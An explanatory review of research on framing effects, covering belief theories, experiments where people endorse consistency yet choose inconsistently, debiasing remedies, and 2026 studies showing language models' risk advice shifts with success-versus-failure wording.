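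Schwitzgebel defends a theory of this kind. In his best-known example, Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a clever comment surprises her more from a black student than from a white one. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after printing. It is more accurate to say when the computer crashes than to call it stable or unstable.

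Others disagree, holding that people whose words and actions conflict believe what they say. Marley-Payne calls this view intellectualism in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. Schwitzgebel rejects it in a later essay, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, arguing that we should care most about how people act and react overall.

An evaluator doesn't have to decide between the intellectualist and dispositionalist theories of belief. Suppose 100 people affirm that two framings are equivalent, and 60 of them then treat the framings differently. An intellectualist says that all 100 believed in the equivalence and 60 failed to act on it. A dispositionalist says that 40 fully believed in it and the other 60 were somewhere between believing and not believing. On either view, another person from the same population who affirms the equivalence has a 40% chance of treating the framings alike.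 Belief predicts behaviour better on the dispositionalist theory because that theory requires more for someone to count as believing, but the evaluator has observed only the affirmation and can't tell from it whether the person meets that requirement.

A single framing effect may not count against full belief. Schwitzgebel allows that a man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes it will hold him, because his reaction departs only narrowly from what we would expect of someone with that belief. A doctor who correctly converts between survival and death rates all day but is swayed by the wording once might be a similar case.

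### How much an affirmation should change an estimate

An affirmation could still be useful evidence without being proof. How useful it is depends on how much more often consistent systems affirm an equivalence than inconsistent ones do. Here a consistent system is one that treats the two framings alike. Suppose that half of all systems are consistent, that 98% of the consistent ones affirm the equivalence, and that 90% of the inconsistent ones do too. These figures are made up, but a high rate among inconsistent systems is plausible when the equivalence is a matter of subtraction and both framings are in view. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that a system is consistent, given that it affirms:

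(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.49 / 0.94 ≈ 52%

In a group of 200 systems, 98 consistent ones and 90 inconsistent ones would affirm the equivalence, so selecting those that affirm it leaves the evaluator with almost the same mixture as before. Asking again would not help much. Five affirmations would raise the probability that a system is consistent to 60% if they were independent, but they would not be, since a system that can do the subtraction once will probably do it every time.

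A denial is more informative than an affirmation. Of the same 200 systems, 2 consistent ones and 10 inconsistent ones would deny the equivalence, so a denial lowers the probability of consistency from 50% to 17%. A system that classifies two problems as different is less likely to answer them alike. But only 12 of the 200 systems would deny the equivalence, so the evaluator would seldom get this evidence.

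An affirmation would be much stronger evidence of consistency if inconsistent systems rarely gave one. If only 20% of them did, an affirmation would raise the probability of consistency from 50% to 83%. This could happen when the equivalence is hard to see and those who see it then choose consistently. The pair of money decisions is close to such a case, since someone who works out unprompted that the popular combination is $10 worse will probably not choose it.

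It would also help if a system mentioned the equivalence while answering just one framing. A respondent who reads only that 400 people will die, and remarks that this means 200 will live, has evidently thought of the other description. She may still let the wording she was given decide her answer, so her remark doesn't guarantee consistency. To find out how well any kind of affirmation predicts consistent treatment, the evaluator would need to test a sample of systems on both framings and compare the results with what those systems affirm.

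### Treating framings alike without recognising the equivalence

The inference also fails in the other direction. A program that always picks the sure option will do so in both versions of the disease problem, so its net shift and disagreement rate are both zero, even though it cannot compare the two versions.

People can choose consistently across two framings without recognising that they are equivalent. Someone who refuses on principle to gamble with lives will choose the sure programme under either wording, and may never have noticed that 200 saved out of 600 means 400 dead. Another person might insist the two versions are different problems and happen to prefer the sure programme in both.

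The reason a system's answers to the disease problem match matters when the evaluator wants to predict its answers to other framing pairs, but not when the evaluator cares only about the disease problem. A habit of picking the sure option doesn't help someone rate ground beef described as 85% lean or 15% fat, because neither description involves a gamble. A person whose answers to the disease problem match only because of that habit may still rate the beef differently under the two descriptions.

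## People who endorse consistency and still choose inconsistently

Measuring how often people affirm an equivalence and still treat the two framings differently requires both observations from the same people. Frisch, in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects* (1989), collected both from 31 students in introductory psychology courses, who answered nine pairs of problems on a computer. She separated the two problems in each pair and mixed in unrelated ones. Afterwards she showed the students each pair together and asked whether "the two situations should be treated the same way or differently".

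One of the pairs was the disease problem, which students answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the sure programme) to 10 (definitely the gamble). Their answers averaged 4.4 in the lives-saved version and 6.4 in the deaths version. Although 65% of the students gave the two versions different answers, only 10% said the versions should be treated differently.

Of the 31 students, 65% answered the versions differently, and 10% didn't say that the versions should be treated the same. Frisch doesn't report how far these groups overlap, but even if the whole 10% answered differently, at least 55% of the students did so while saying that the versions should be treated the same. That is between 17 and 20 of the roughly 28 students who said this. An evaluator who predicted consistent answers from what those 28 said would have been wrong about most of them.

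The sample of 31 is small, so the margin of error on 55% is about 18 percentage points either way. The scale also makes inconsistency look more common than it would in a simple choice between two programmes, because a student who moved from 4 to 5 counts as having answered differently. Frisch doesn't say how many students crossed the middle of the scale.

Another of her pairs gives a rough idea of how much answers vary without a framing effect. In one version, a petrol station charges 90 cents a gallon for cash and 5 cents extra for credit. In the other, it charges 95 cents for credit and takes off 5 cents for cash. The averages were almost the same (3.0 and 3.2), so there was no framing effect, yet 23% of students gave different numbers for the two versions. If answers to the disease problem had the same background variation, it would account for about a third of the 65%. It could account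 for more, since people usually know how they pay for petrol but have rarely thought about how to fight an epidemic.

### True and pseudo framing effects

Frisch calls it a *true* framing effect when people treat two versions differently but agree, on comparing them, that they should be treated the same. In a *pseudo* framing effect, people compare the versions and still think the different treatment is right. In her clearest example of a pseudo effect, students imagined developing painful tennis elbow and estimated how often they would play in the next six months. They said 10.2 times on average if they had paid $300 to join a club, and 5.8 times if they hadn't. Economists generally hold that money already spent shouldn't affect the decision, but most of the students thought it should.

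The table gives Frisch's percentages for all nine pairs. The last column comes from the same subtraction as the 55%.

| Pair | Answered differently | Said the two should be treated differently | Answered differently but said "the same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease: lives saved or deaths | 65% | 10% | at least 55% |
| Late appetiser: waiter forgot or kitchen is busy | 80% | 36% | at least 44% |
| Petrol: surcharge or discount | 23% | 0% | 23% |
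| Restaurant wine: $5 mark-up or $5 corking fee | 58% | 36% | at least 22% |
| Rich cheesecake: bought or free | 39% | 23% | at least 16% |
| Trip to save $5: on a jacket or a calculator | 52% | 43% | at least 9% |
| Tennis elbow: paid for a club or not | 77% | 73% | at least 4% |
| Beer on the beach: from a hotel or a grocery | 55% | 60% | 0% or more |
| Old wine: selling price or buying price | 77% | 80% | 0% or more |

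Only the disease and petrol pairs describe the same facts twice. In the other pairs, the situations differ, though in ways that standard economic theory treats as irrelevant. It is therefore not surprising that more students defended giving different answers to those pairs.

Some of Frisch's figures conflict. Her text gives 80% for tennis where her table has 73%, and the text gives both 60% and 90% for the beer. The disease figures are the same in both places.

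Frisch labels each problem by what most students did, so the label doesn't show what any one student did. She calls the beer problem a pseudo effect, but 40% of students said its versions should be treated the same, and all of them could have been among the 55% who answered them differently.

Some groups are less strict about the disease problem than these students were. In a fuller study in 1993, Frisch found that people who had switched disagreed with those who hadn't.

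Kahneman and Tversky described puzzled respondents who wanted both to keep their conflicting answers and to be consistent. These respondents seem to show a true framing effect, but Kahneman and Tversky give no data on how many people they confronted or how many reacted this way. Frisch's results make the observation more credible, though she didn't ask students whether they still felt drawn to both answers.

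### Moral judgments

Wording also affects judgments of right and wrong. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 between-subject experiments with 49,564 participants and found that average moral judgments differed by half a standard deviation between the two framings. Correcting for publication bias reduced the difference to 0.22 standard deviations.

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) criticised earlier work for relying entirely on comparisons between separate groups, and tested four types of moral framing on the same people. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

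In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. They saw the cases separately and answered on a six-point scale. Answers differed in 62% of the 6,565 pairs. Each participant's gaps added up to 5.16 points on average, or about 1.7 points for each pair that differed, which is more than the scale's smallest step of one point.

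Part of that 62% would probably appear even if the wording never changed. To measure that part, researchers have to ask people identical questions more than once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) did this in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, giving people the same moral dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. Subtracting that kind of instability from the 62% would give a better estimate of how much the difference between the paired cases contributes.

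### Endorsing a rule in advance

Frisch's students compared the versions only after answering them. People who commit to consistency beforehand might do better. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, with real money and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They used axioms, which in decision theory are the basic rules that rational choices should obey.

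In the first stage, participants saw each axiom as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They could let the axiom choose for them or make the choice themselves. For example, someone who selected transitivity and picked lottery A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C if that decision came up for payment. To catch people who would agree to anything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, which in this example would give the person C instead.

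Participants selected the standard axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then chose among lotteries in 33 problems. Nielsen and Rehbeck took many of these problems from earlier experiments because people tended to violate the axioms in them.

| Axiom | What it requires | Selected it | Of those, violated it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 38% |
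| Dominance | Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 85% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 43% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, do the same when both are mixed equally with C | 83% | 75% |
| Branch independence | Don't switch when a part shared by both lotteries is replaced in both | 82% | 24% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always pick A over B | 85% | 46% |

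The rates in the last column can't be compared fairly across axioms, because some axioms had more questions and some questions were harder. The consistency axiom is the closest of the six to description invariance. Nearly everyone wanted to follow it, and almost half of those people broke it within the hour. Some of them may have wavered between two lotteries they liked about equally.

People who had selected an axiom violated it in 30% of the relevant choices, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, and the difference could easily be chance. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the same data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. By their counts, people who had selected the relevant axiom made 1,584 of the 1,870 choices that tested one. That means they made about 84% of the choices that obeyed an axiom and about 87% of the choices that violated one. Knowing that a participant endorsed an axiom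 is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a given choice will obey it.

Participants could decline an axiom without rejecting it. Someone who approved of transitivity and expected to follow it anyway had little reason to hand over the decision, so the comparison group may have included some careful people who agreed with the axioms. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran another version in which participants had to pay $1 to make the choice themselves, which gave such people a reason to select the axiom. The main results didn't change.

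### Revising after seeing the conflict

In the last stage, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants every case in which their lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. In one example, a person has selected the rule about irrelevant alternatives. The person picks a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but switches to the 40% chance of $6 when the $7 lottery is removed. Participants saw the rule and both choices, with a neutral explanation of why they conflicted. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

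In 468 cases, participants' lottery choices conflicted with a standard axiom they had endorsed. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of these cases and dropped the axiom in 13%. In 37%, they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as corrected mistakes.

That interpretation is reasonable for some of the axioms. People changed their lottery choices in 79% of conflicts with the consistency axiom and 78% of conflicts with the rule about irrelevant alternatives, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence and 29% with dominance. Bayle and colleagues compared how often people revised to fit each axiom with how often they revised to fit its opposite, and found a clear difference only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They had little data for this comparison on the consistency axiom because only 5% of participants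 had selected its opposite.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, with 500 people, also supports this. It tested only the independence axiom, and participants changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts with the axiom and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Some people seem to change their choices to match whatever rule is shown beside those choices on the screen.

### Replications and weaker results

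Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on the rule about irrelevant alternatives with 451 people in the United States. Those who selected the rule violated it 18% of the time, compared with 19% for those who didn't. This supports the finding that endorsing a rule does not predict following it.

The endorsements look less impressive in the new sample, where 78% of participants selected the rule but 51% selected its opposite. These add up to 129%, so at least 29% must have selected both. They may have misunderstood the diagrams or wanted to avoid making another decision. Whatever the reason, their endorsements are weak evidence of what they accepted.

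Revisions were also much rarer than in the original laboratory experiment. Participants who had selected and violated the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the original experiment, the figures were 71% and 17%. Bayle and colleagues suggest that online participants may pay less attention.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) found less support for the axioms among 349 people in Bonn. In the two main versions of the experiment, participants selected the axioms 61% of the time. These versions showed what both lotteries would pay on the same random draw, so participants could see, for example, that a draw paying nothing under one lottery would have paid €30 under the other. Someone who hates the regret of missing out in this way may have a good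 reason to violate an axiom.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation intentional if the participant, after reviewing it, declined the axiom and went on violating it. They call it a mistake if the participant finally endorsed the axiom and changed their choices to fit it. In about 60% of cases, participants had never violated the axiom. Another 25% met one of these definitions, and about 70% of those were intentional. The remaining 15% or so were harder to classify, and included cases where participants ended the experiment endorsing an axiom and still violating it, even though they had just seen the axiom and their choices side by side.

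Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky reported a similar experiment much earlier, in *Who accepts Savage's axiom?* (1974). It concerned a principle of the statistician Leonard Savage that is closely related to independence. Independence requires, for example, that someone who prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45 also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. But many people choose the sure $30 in the first pair and the chance of $45 in the second.

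Slovic and Tversky gave participants arguments for and against choices of this kind and then let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that few changed their minds. According to Herweg and colleagues, Humphrey and Kruse ran a larger replication with real payments, in which people systematically violated Savage's principle only after reading the arguments.

It may matter that Slovic and Tversky's participants read arguments for and against the axiom, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw only an abstract rule. People may accept such a rule just because it sounds sensible, a criticism that Herweg and colleagues attribute to the economist Daniel Benjamin and his co-authors. The choice of axiom probably matters too, since independence was one of the axioms that Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were least willing to revise their choices to fit.

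Unlike most of Frisch's students, people who hear the argument for an axiom and reject it have broken a rule they don't accept, so their choices don't conflict with anything they have affirmed. The best evidence of people falling short of their own standard comes from cases where almost everyone accepts the standard, such as the disease problem and the consistency axiom.

### What revisions say about unprompted choices

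When people revise a choice to fit an axiom, they show what they prefer when they can see the rule, their choices and an explanation of the conflict. They had none of that help when they first chose, and people rarely have it in everyday life.

The 30% violation rate is therefore a better guide to what participants would do next than the 47% revision rate. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not follow the revisions with a new set of lotteries, so we can't tell from their results whether people who had corrected one violation later committed fewer. Even after revising, participants could still be paid according to their original choices.

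Not every revision is a considered judgment. A person who wavers between two lotteries may pick the other one when asked again. Because Nielsen and Rehbeck reopened only the choices that conflicted with an axiom, some of these changes would have looked like corrections. Their online experiment also included the cognitive reflection test, a short set of questions that measures whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. Participants with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If people revised towards the axiom simply because they had thought carefully, one would expect the opposite pattern, though Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlation has more than one possible explanation.

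Failing to revise is just as ambiguous, and fatigue probably explains some of it. Participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last. In the version with the $1 charge, where participants had more conflicts to work through, the share rose from 33% to 65%.

People are also poor at spotting their own inconsistencies without help. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments in the United Kingdom, with 814 and 1,623 people. In both, participants were more likely to recognise an inconsistency in somebody else's judgments than in their own. A person may therefore be able to say that two cases deserve the same answer, and criticise a friend who answers them differently, without noticing the same inconsistency in their own answers.

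People who notice an inconsistency don't always correct it either. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants could reconsider their moral judgments, and those who openly recognised that their answers were inconsistent were more likely to bring them closer together. But some of them left the inconsistency alone, while other participants reduced theirs without ever acknowledging it.

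## What reduces framing effects in people

Researchers have tried to reduce framing effects by teaching people about them, making people think harder, and showing them the other framing. They have also changed the order in which people think of reasons and how the problem is laid out.

Comparing these remedies requires a common measure of effect size. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. For a choice between two options, *d* can be converted to percentages by calculating *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), then adding half of *r* to 50% for one framing and subtracting it from 50% for the other. Kühberger puts the framing effect in the disease problem at about *d* = 0.60. This makes *r* about 0.29, which is roughly like 64% of people choosing an option under one framing and 36% under the other. Some researchers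 instead report Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples.

### Warnings and teaching

Someone who knows that wording can sway a choice could try describing the options another way before choosing. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) examined whether teaching can reduce cognitive biases. They found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, and the average benefit across the 41 studies they combined was *g* = 0.26. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the lessons did better than about 60% of the students who didn't.

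That benefit is small, and it may be even smaller for framing. The trials covered cognitive biases in general, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's beliefs. Every study had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the published trials may be more favourable than the unpublished ones. Students improved on the tasks the lessons targeted, but Swaryandini and colleagues couldn't tell whether they would make better decisions outside the classroom. This matters for framing because a student in a lesson on framing effects knows to look for a second description, while a patient reading a leaflet has no such cue.

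A warning given just before the choice would supply the cue. Cheng and Wu (2010), in *Debiasing the framing effect*, studied warnings together with involvement, meaning how much a decision matters to the person making it. According to *The reversing influence of involvement on the framing effect*, higher involvement makes the framing effect larger in emotional choices, such as those about human lives, and smaller in choices that people make on rational grounds. A warning that mainly makes people feel that more is at stake could therefore increase the framing effect in the disease problem.

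### Thinking harder

Many researchers have assumed that framing effects come from careless reading and would shrink if people thought more. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, tested this on 365 Princeton students, using seven problems that included the disease problem. Each student saw only one version of a problem, and half had to explain their choices in writing. All also filled in a questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard.

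All seven problems produced framing effects. In the disease problem, 28% of students took the gamble in the lives-saved version and 68% in the deaths version. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests for interactions among framing, written explanations and need for cognition. Only one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and in that one the framing effect was stronger among students who explained their choices. In a choice between surgery and radiation therapy, the framing had a clear effect only on those students. Need for cognition was almost unrelated to how often a student's answers followed the framing (a correlation of 0.02).

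Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, also found no benefit from a thoughtful disposition. They ran two experiments, with 190 and 316 people, using a version of the disease problem that specified exact numbers. None of their measures of thinking style, which included need for cognition and the cognitive reflection test, predicted who would choose in line with the framing.

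These results make sense if people think hard about the description they are given. Someone who reads that 400 people will die can think about those deaths for a long time without counting the survivors. LeBoeuf and Shafir also cite many earlier experiments in which experts were as susceptible to framing as novices, and some in which incentives made no difference.

Some experiments did find that having to justify a choice reduces framing effects. In an experiment by Sieck and Yates, people who had to justify their choice showed a smaller framing effect in the disease problem, but only after the researchers had made them think about it for 50 minutes. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that choices in the two versions still differed by 18 percentage points. Takemura found that justification removed the effect in one experiment but not in another.

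Thinking too little does seem to increase framing effects. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* reports larger effects under time pressure, in both hypothetical gambles and gambles with real incentives. But slowing people down may not help. In *Framing, Fast and Slow*, Lawson, Larrick and colleagues varied how quickly 1,846 participants made decisions. Those they slowed down were no more consistent than those who chose at their own speed.

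### Seeing both framings

In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with other tasks in between and the programmes renamed. The two versions led 28% of the students to choose differently, and three quarters of those students switched in the direction that the framing predicts.

This time, 79% of students who scored high on need for cognition gave consistent answers, compared with 65% of those who scored low. But the framing swayed both groups equally on the version they read first, so the more thoughtful students were better only at matching their second answer to their first.

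A person can deliberately match their answers only if they notice that the two problems are the same. Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, showed 72 students both versions of the disease problem and asked them what the researcher was trying to find out. Only 32% gave an acceptable answer, even though it was enough to say that rewording the question might change the choice. More students may have noticed that the problems were the same, since recognising a repeated problem is easier than guessing why a researcher repeated it.

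Noticing the repetition may not be enough either. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018) reports three experiments on whether researchers need to separate the two versions with unrelated questions or a delay. Aczel and colleagues found framing effects without either, and no convincing evidence that adding them improved the tests. They think this fits theories in which the two versions are not really the same task. Fisher similarly argues that people may read a description differently when they see it alone.

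Still, seeing one version does affect how people answer the other. Lambdin and Shaffer had another 89 students answer both versions, one right after the other. In their first answers, 76% of those who read the lives-saved version chose the sure programme, compared with 27% of those who read the deaths version. Subtracting these first answers from the totals gives the second answers. Of the 44 students who read the lives-saved version second, 21 (48%) chose the sure programme, as did 18 of the 45 (40%) who read the deaths version second. The gap between the versions was therefore 49 points in the first answers and 8 in the second.

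This drop may have occurred because reading both versions helped students work out what they really preferred, so the wording stopped mattering. Or many students may have repeated their first answer, even when the first wording had produced it. The totals don't show which happened, because either would bring the second answers closer together.

Varying which version comes first can show whether people work out a settled preference or just match their second answer to the first. If they have a settled preference, the order shouldn't affect which option they choose. Lawson and colleagues tried this with risky choices, putting both versions on the same page. When the gain version came first, more people chose the sure option in both versions. The researchers conclude that people anchor on the first framing they read and make their second answer agree with it.

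A person who repeats her first answer when she reads the second version has a disagreement rate of zero, so she passes a test that compares her two answers. She still violates description invariance, because the wording she read first determined both answers. She would choose the sure programme twice if she read the lives-saved version first, and gamble twice if she read the deaths version first.

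People who are consistent only because they repeat their first answer should become less consistent as they forget it. LeBoeuf and Shafir report that when Levin and colleagues left a week between the versions, people with a high need for cognition were no more consistent than anyone else. This suggests that their advantage in the 50-minute experiment depended on remembering the first version.

Lawson and colleagues found a more lasting difference. In their main experiment, some participants saw only one version of each problem in each of two sessions, held at least 24 hours apart. Even then, people who scored well on numeracy or cognitive reflection were more consistent. Perhaps they converted the descriptions into a common form. One problem asked how healthy a man is who gets 80% of his calories from food other than dessert, or 20% from dessert, and a numerate person may do that subtraction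 out of habit. But their answers may also just have varied less at random, which would make them look more consistent even if the wording affected them as much as anyone else. That could also explain why Mandel and Kapler, who compared separate groups, found no advantage for reflective people.

### Changing the order of thoughts

Query theory explains framing effects by the order in which people think of reasons. According to this theory, a person choosing between two options first searches memory for reasons to take one, then for reasons to take the other. The first search interferes with the second, so the person finds more reasons for the option they consider first. The wording affects the choice by changing which option that is.

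Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested this on a disease problem with 720 people at risk. Participants wrote down their thoughts one at a time before choosing, and afterwards marked which programme each thought favoured. On average, they listed 1.18 more thoughts for the sure programme than for the gamble in the lives-saved version, but only 0.41 more in the deaths version. Thoughts favouring the sure programme also tended to come earlier in the lives-saved version, though this difference was just short of statistical significance.

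If the order of thoughts helps produce the framing effect, reversing it should weaken the effect. Wall and colleagues told new participants which programme to argue for first. Some began with the programme the framing already favoured, which is the sure programme when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths. Others began with the opposite programme. Wall and colleagues repeated the experiments with a more vivid problem about children with Ebola, illustrated with photographs.

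The table gives the size of the framing effect in each case, calculated from Wall and colleagues' regression results. A figure of 2.0 means the odds of choosing the sure programme were twice as high with the lives-saved wording as with the deaths wording, and 1.0 would mean no effect.

| Problem | Thoughts in any order | Favoured programme first | Opposite programme first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard disease | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
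| Ebola in children | 3.5 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Starting with the opposite programme greatly reduced the framing effect compared with starting with the favoured one. But people outside an experiment think of reasons in whatever order comes naturally, so the first column is the better baseline. Against that baseline, reversing the order roughly halved the effect in the Ebola problem and did not change it in the standard one. This comparison is rough because the first column comes from separate, smaller experiments (170 people for the standard problem).

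*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers on several kinds of choice. Changing the order of people's thoughts reduced the framing effect from *d* = 0.92 to *d* = 0.39. In percentages, this is like going from a 71–29 split between the two framings to a 60–40 split.

This is the largest reduction from any remedy with a pooled estimate, though the starting figure of 0.92 is well above Kühberger's 0.60 for the disease problem. If many of the experiments told the comparison group to start with the favoured option, as Wall and colleagues did, the benefit over ordinary thinking is smaller than the estimate. Composto and colleagues found that the order and content of people's thoughts accounted for only part of the framing effect.

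Query theory may also explain why some forms of effort work better than others. A person asked to justify her choice can give the reasons the wording has already brought to mind. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (2008), young adults listed the advantages and disadvantages of every treatment before choosing, so they had to think of reasons for the treatment that the wording made less attractive. The comparison group showed a framing effect in two of three medical cases, and the group that made lists did not show one in either of those two.

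### Changing the format

Another approach is to change the problem so that the wording has less influence. In an example Lambdin and Shaffer took from Tversky and Kahneman for their experiment, students chose between two lotteries whose prizes depended on the colour of a marble, then between the same two lotteries in a shorter format.

| Format | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% nothing, 6% win $45, 1% win $30, 1% lose $15, 2% lose $15 | 90% nothing, 6% win $45, 1% win $45, 1% lose $10, 2% lose $15 |
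| Short | 90% nothing, 6% win $45, 1% win $30, 3% lose $15 | 90% nothing, 7% win $45, 1% lose $10, 2% lose $15 |

Students chose between two lotteries in both a long and a short format, and half saw the short format first. In the long format, the second lottery is at least as good at every step, and 96% of students chose it. The short format merges outcomes that pay the same amount, so the steps no longer line up and the first lottery appears to have more ways to win. Only 33% chose the second lottery this time. At least 63% of students therefore chose the better lottery in one format and the worse one in the other, within a few minutes.

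Kahneman and Tversky proposed converting every version of a problem into one standard representation, which would avoid such reversals. The only other way they could think of to guarantee invariance was to choose by the statistical average of the outcomes. This has some appeal when lives are at stake, though the options in the disease problem have the same average. It is a poor guide to financial choices, because people can reasonably pay to avoid risk, and it doesn't apply to outcomes that have no objective measure.

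Besides being hard to choose, a standard representation is hard to use. People naturally think of money as gains and losses from where they are now, so advice to think in terms of total wealth is hard to follow. A complete representation would also have to combine every decision a person faces at the same time. Most people could not do this in their heads even for the pair of money decisions in which the popular combination was $10 worse. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

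Leland, Schneider and Wilcox's *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty* defines a transparent presentation mathematically and gives step-by-step procedures for constructing one. These procedures help with lotteries, where the probabilities and prizes are already settled, but not with public health, where the difficulty is deciding which deaths to count.

A much smaller change of format can also have a large effect. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) repeats an experiment by Kühberger and Tanner on environmental problems such as polluted water and diseased fish. With the usual wording, 30% of Kühberger and Tanner's participants took the gamble when the outcomes were described as gains, and 61% when they were described as losses. When other participants read a version that left out the gamble's outcome in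 which nothing is saved, or nothing is lost, 52% took the gamble for gains and 48% for losses, so the framing effect disappeared. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among 1,119 people in China.

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that leaving the zero outcome out of the gamble's description weakens the framing effect. Prospect theory doesn't predict this, because an outcome of zero adds nothing to an option's value. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people reduce numbers to a simple gist, such as "some" or "none". With the usual wording about lives saved, the sure programme saves some people, while the gamble saves some or none, so the sure programme looks better. With the wording about deaths, some people die under the sure programme, while some or none die under the gamble, so the gamble looks better. Without the "none", the gist of both options is "some", and neither has an advantage.

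The near-even split comes from comparing different groups, so it doesn't show that each person would have answered both versions the same way. Experiments on spelling out the whole outcome of the sure option have given conflicting results, so not every change of format works reliably.

### Changing what people affirm or how they choose

People can learn from lessons and warnings that a change of wording alone shouldn't change their choice, and from seeing both framings that a particular pair is equivalent. But learning this can't help much if they already accept the equivalence, as 90% of Frisch's students did for the disease problem. They lack a reminder when they see only one version. Showing them both versions provides that reminder, but they may then give matching answers by simply repeating their first one.

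Reversing the order of thoughts and changing the format affect the process that produces the choice. They can reduce the framing effect in people who never learn that a second framing exists, and so could not affirm that the two are equivalent. In the lottery problem, the changed format leads nearly everyone to the better option. But someone else usually has to apply these remedies. An adviser has to know which programme the wording favours before telling a person which one to argue for first, and only whoever writes a leaflet can change how it presents the risks.

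A person deciding alone can follow Kahneman and Tversky's advice to describe the problem in several ways and check whether her preference changes. If it stays the same, she has some reason to trust it. If it changes, she has learned that her first answer depended on the wording, but she still needs some other reason to choose between the options.

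## Language models that recognise an equivalence and fail to use it

Several experiments from 2026 tested language models on pairs of framings, presenting each framing in a separate conversation. The results show how the models treat the framings, but not whether they would affirm that the two are equivalent.

### Advice about risky decisions

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether a model's advice depends on how the user states a probability. They used 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In each, someone is considering a step such as starting a treatment or making an investment. One version of each scenario gives the chance of success, for example 60%, and the other gives the chance of not succeeding, 40%. The model had to recommend the step (yes), advise against it (no)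 or answer "uncertain".

Seven models gave different recommendations for the two wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 pairs (32.4%). In 1,301 pairs, the model answered "uncertain" when given the chance of success and "no" when given the chance of failure. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts make up 92% of the changes, so the failure wording mostly moved the advice towards "no". Only 42 pairs (0.6%) switched between "yes" and "no". An evaluator who counted only these complete reversals would have missed nearly all the changes, even though a patient who hears "no" instead of "uncertain" has received different advice.

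GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its recommendation in 63.3% of pairs. The other six models ranged from 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33.4% (GPT-5), with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%. The models also rated the risk of each step, and the wording affected their ratings most when success was unlikely. At a 20% chance of success, the wording about failure raised the rating by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.11 points at an 80% chance.

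Chance explains only a small part of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues took three of the models and 32 of the scenarios, rewrote the prompts in a conversational style, and ran each prompt three times. Two answers to the same version differed 7.1% of the time, while answers to different versions differed 34.3%. With the original prompts, the same three models and 32 scenarios gave a disagreement rate of 36.8%, higher than the 32.4% for all seven models, probably because GPT-4o-mini was one of the three.

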